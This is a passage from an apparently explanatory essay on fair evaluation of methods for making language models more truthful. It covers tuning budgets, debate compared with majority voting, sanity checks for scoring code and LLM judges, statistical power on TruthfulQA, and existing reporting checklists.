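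Because any single tuning budget can mislead, researchers should report how scores change with budget. For each method, they can plot the expected best development score after trying 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 hyperparameter settings, as Dodge and colleagues proposed, using the unbiased formula from Tang and colleagues. A second plot with compute on the horizontal axis shows whether the methods rank differently when budget is measured in compute. If a baseline's curve is still rising at 40 settings, its budget was too small. The curves don't show whether the hyperparameter ranges were badly chosen, so the paper should list those too.

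### Matching the compute per answer

Some methods, most clearly debate, use more compute every time they answer a question. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced debate to make models more accurate, and acknowledges that it uses more compute than other prompting techniques. The natural baseline is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is used.

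The original paper compared debate with a vote among three answers, one for each debater. But three debaters generate six answers after one round of debate and nine after two. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
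| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate slightly beats a vote among three answers but loses by 5 points to a vote among nine, so the strength of this baseline depends on the number of answers. For this reason, *Remember and Reweight* (2026), which proposes a new form of debate, compares it with a vote among nine answers. The paper reports that voting accuracy rose on all three models tested as the number of answers increased from three to six to nine.

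Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a theory of why debate adds so little. Suppose that each debater spreads a total weight *A* over the possible answers and puts α of it on the right one. It then answers correctly with probability p = α/A. After reading *N* answers, of which *c* are right, it adds one unit of weight for each answer it has read. Its new probability of being right is

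p′ = (α + c) / (A + N)

If all debaters start with the same beliefs, *c* is pN on average. The expected value of p′ is then (pA + pN) / (A + N), which equals p. Debate therefore changes individual debaters' answers but doesn't improve their average accuracy.

Choi and colleagues found that, with Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on five debaters' first answers averaged 76.9% over seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. That lead came entirely from the two mathematics tests, and the same form of debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points on the other five. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting beat the best form of debate on six of the seven tests.

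The theory assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, which seems too strict. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that debaters corrected mistakes about twice as often as they abandoned right answers. Even so, voting did about as well or better with the same number of answers. These are averages over 23 open models, with three debaters and three rounds (nine answers) on one side and nine independent answers on the other:

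| Test | One answer | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were right) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Of these tests, the biographies come closest to testing factuality, but their 9-point gap is hard to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from nine biographies of each person and scored the whole pool without taking a vote, whereas a user would receive only one biography. Among the other four tests, only the 2-point gap on CommonsenseQA was statistically significant.

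Debate takes more computation than voting for the same number of answers, because debaters also have to read one another's answers. In this study, debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that debate used 12.3 times as many tokens as a single answer on a set of hard arithmetic problems, and that accuracy fell from 73.0% without communication to 72.0% with it. Researchers should therefore match total tokens, or at least report them.

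Technical limits can also put one method at a disadvantage without anyone noticing. Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 1.8 points behind voting, but long debates had overflowed the models' context windows, leaving empty final answers that counted as wrong. The gap disappeared when they enlarged the windows. On a set of very hard science questions, a cap cut off some models' reasoning and hurt voting more than debate. Debate led by 3.2 points with the cap in place and trailed by 0.6 after they removed it.

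Debate does sometimes beat voting when both use the same number of calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) used debate to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten GPT-4o calls each, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%. According to the paper, debate still used more context, so users have to decide whether a point of accuracy is worth the extra context.

### Testing the code and the judges

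Before comparing methods, researchers should check that their shared scoring code gives no credit where none is due. Four tests are cheap.

One test of the scoring code is to add the same constant to every logit. All scores must stay the same, because softmax cancels the constant. DoLa's original multiple-choice scoring would have failed this test. The test has to cover the new method's output as well as the unmodified model's, because the fault affected only DoLa's scores.

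A method must reproduce the baseline's answers when its strength is set to zero. If it doesn't, the two setups probably differ in something else, such as the prompt or a repetition penalty. Running the baseline twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

Steering in a random direction should produce no gain. If it does, either any disturbance helps or the score goes up because of a side effect such as shorter answers. Testing a single random direction gives weak evidence, so researchers should try about twenty and tune the strength for each as they do for the real direction. If the real direction is no better than a random one, it has only a 1 in 21 chance of beating all twenty.

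Free-form answers also need judges, and a second judge from the same company may add little information. Ferreira and colleagues used two judges from OpenAI and one from Google to check the biographies. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.76 between the two OpenAI judges, although one was six times as large as the other. It was only 0.32 to 0.57 between an OpenAI judge and Google's. The choice of judge affected the study's findings, because giving debaters unusual personalities significantly reduced accuracy according to Google's judge but not according to either of OpenAI's.

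A paper should report how often each method refuses and how long its answers are, along with the shares of answers that are true, informative, and both. Refusal rates matter because the biography score ignores people whom a model declines to write about. One of the smallest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, had the highest score for single answers, but it belongs to a family that declined up to 10 of the 40 subjects.

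### A worked example with 817 questions

Suppose a team wants to know whether a steering method beats simpler alternatives on TruthfulQA. It puts 200 questions in the training set, 200 in the development set and 417 in the test set, keeping questions about the same misconception in the same set.

Greedy decoding needs no tuning. The other five baselines and the steering method get 40 settings each:

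| Method | 40 settings |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 40 values |
| Honesty prompt | 40 wordings |
| Few-shot prompting | 40 selections of training questions |
| Chain of thought | 40 wordings |
| LoRA | 5 learning rates × 4 sizes × 2 lengths of training |
| Steering | 5 numbers of heads × 8 strengths |

The search produces 6 × 40 × 200 = 48,000 answers, about as many as 59 full runs of TruthfulQA. After the search and before using the test set, the team picks each method's best setting and names the main comparison, which is steering against the baseline that did best on the development set.

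The development scores will be too high. If settings change answers at the rate Sun observed for one method (160 out of 817), the noise in a score on 200 questions has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The best of 40 independent settings with no real benefit would appear to gain 6.8 points. Scoring the chosen setting on the test set removes this false gain, but it can't recover a good setting that the team rejected because it scored low by chance.

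On the 417 test questions, about 82 answers would change at the same rate. The standard deviation of the difference is √82 / 417, or 2.2 points, so the smallest effect that the team would detect 80% of the time is

2.8 × 2.2 ≈ 6.1 points

To reach significance, steering needs at least 50 wins against 32 losses, a measured gain of 4.3 points. The test may be less sensitive in practice, because a steered model and a prompted one probably differ on more questions than a steered model and its unmodified version. If they differ on 30% of questions, the smallest detectable effect is 7.5 points. The experiment could confirm a large advantage, but a result of "no significant difference" would not rule out a smaller, useful one, so the team should publish the confidence interval.

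The team can make better use of the questions by tuning everything on one half, testing on the other, and then swapping the halves and repeating. All 817 questions then serve as test questions, which lowers the smallest detectable effect from 6.1 to about 4.3 points. The team has to run two searches, and the result evaluates the tuning procedure instead of a single final setting.

### What existing guidelines leave out

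Several published proposals cover parts of this protocol, but none requires both a tuned prompt and matched search budgets.

The seven-point checklist from Sun is the most specific to truthfulness. It asks researchers to

1. report how much the training and test data overlap
2. use judges from more than one model family
3. try at least two sets of judging instructions on the same answers
4. beat the best temperature and top-p settings
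5. report results separately for answers of similar length and for answers that aren't refusals
6. give paired confidence intervals
7. repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds

The checklist would catch many of the faults in judging and statistics. But a method could pass without being compared with a good prompt, even though Sun ended up recommending chain-of-thought prompting. The checklist specifies "matched conditions" for temperature tests, but not how much tuning the method and the baseline should each get.

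Pres and colleagues propose four criteria for evaluating steering. Tests should use open-ended text, account for the probabilities the model assigns, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline. Their baseline is the unsteered model, which they note most existing evaluations already include. These criteria help show whether steering changes a model's behaviour, but not whether it is the best way to do so.

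*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to naming the problem. Its 32-item checklist asks researchers to describe their tuning and justify their baselines, and it warns that a baseline chosen by a different selection method could be weak. But the checklist is for scientists who use machine learning to study something else, and it excludes research on new methods. It is also a reporting standard, so researchers could tune their method and baselines unequally and still comply by reporting that they did.

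Reporting rules can change what researchers do. Kapoor and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. The next year the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them, and the share rose above 75%, though other pressures may have contributed.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test four steering methods in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They choose each method's strength once, on separate calibration data, and then keep it fixed so that researchers can't retune it for every condition. To pass, a method must control the behaviour, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changes. On the hallucination test, ITI raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 88% but left Qwen2.5-7B at 52%. However, the benchmark includes only steering methods and multiple-choice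 questions, so it can't show whether a prompt would give better free-form answers.

### A paper that tuned its rivals

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) shows that much of the protocol is practical. The paper studies models that ignore a supplied passage when it contradicts what they learned in training. The usual contrastive remedy, context-aware decoding, subtracts the prediction the model makes without the passage. The new method, AoR, first checks whether the answer from ordinary decoding appears in the passage, and uses contrastive decoding only if it doesn't.

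Lee and colleagues chose the contrastive settings on a development set, then kept them fixed for all six models and all tasks. They also gave confidence intervals from paired comparisons and counted the tokens each method processed:

| Method | Passages that contradict the model | Ordinary passages | Tokens relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict prompt ("answer only from the passage") | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
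| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Strict prompt and context-aware decoding | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| AoR | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Lee and colleagues then gave the rivals parts of their new method, AoR. AoR beats the strongest rival by 4.4 points when the two kinds of passage count equally, but the lead shrinks to 1.7 points if that rival also keeps every plain answer found in the passage. In another test, they replaced AoR's contrastive step with ordinary new samples, and about half of its gain over sampling remained. Checking the answer therefore contributes about as much as contrastive decoding does.

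The comparison still has gaps. Every method samples its answers at random, and the main results omit greedy decoding. Similar gains in models that read images did not hold up against that baseline. The strict prompt comes from earlier work, so a better one may exist.

### Objections to matched budgets

Prompt wordings and steering strengths have no common unit of effort, so testing equal numbers of each could favour either side. Forty strengths cover most of what that one setting can do, while 40 prompts are a tiny sample of the possible sentences. But a person who writes prompts also brings experience that the count leaves out. Having a language model write the candidate prompts makes the effort easier to count and repeat. Researchers can also test whether the result holds when the number of prompts changes. If steering beats both the best of 40 prompts and the best of 400, they don't need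 to know exactly how many prompts match one steering strength in effort. If the ranking changes, it depends on how much effort each method gets.

Compute is a more serious obstacle for small groups, especially with large models. A group can try all 40 settings on 50 development questions and only the best ten on the other 150, which takes 3,500 answers per method instead of 8,000 but risks discarding a good setting early. Sharing saves more compute, because if one team publishes its tuned baselines' answers to every question, later teams can run only their own method and use paired tests to compare it with those baselines. Ferreira and colleagues released their scored outputs for this purpose. A group that can't run a baseline can also make a narrower claim, for example that its method beats prompting, without mentioning fine-tuning.

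A method may also matter for what it reveals about the model, whatever its score, and then a prompt is the wrong baseline. To test the claim that a direction inside the model represents truth, researchers should compare that direction with random ones and try it on new kinds of question. A lower score than few-shot prompting wouldn't refute the claim. But a paper that presents a method for this reason shouldn't lead with a gain in truthfulness over an unprompted model, because readers will take that as a claim about usefulness.

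Letting each method's advocates tune it is one way to settle disputes over effort. They know its weak points and want it to win, which is how the inventors of min-p found a mistake in their critics' test. But all sides have to take part, whereas the replies to AxBench improved only the autoencoders. In a joint contest, every team would get the same development questions, compute limit and deadline, and an outsider would hold the test questions and do the final scoring. The main difficulty is that few researchers have a stake in greedy decoding or a well-written prompt, so the organisers would have to recruit a team for the simple baselines and reward it for winning.
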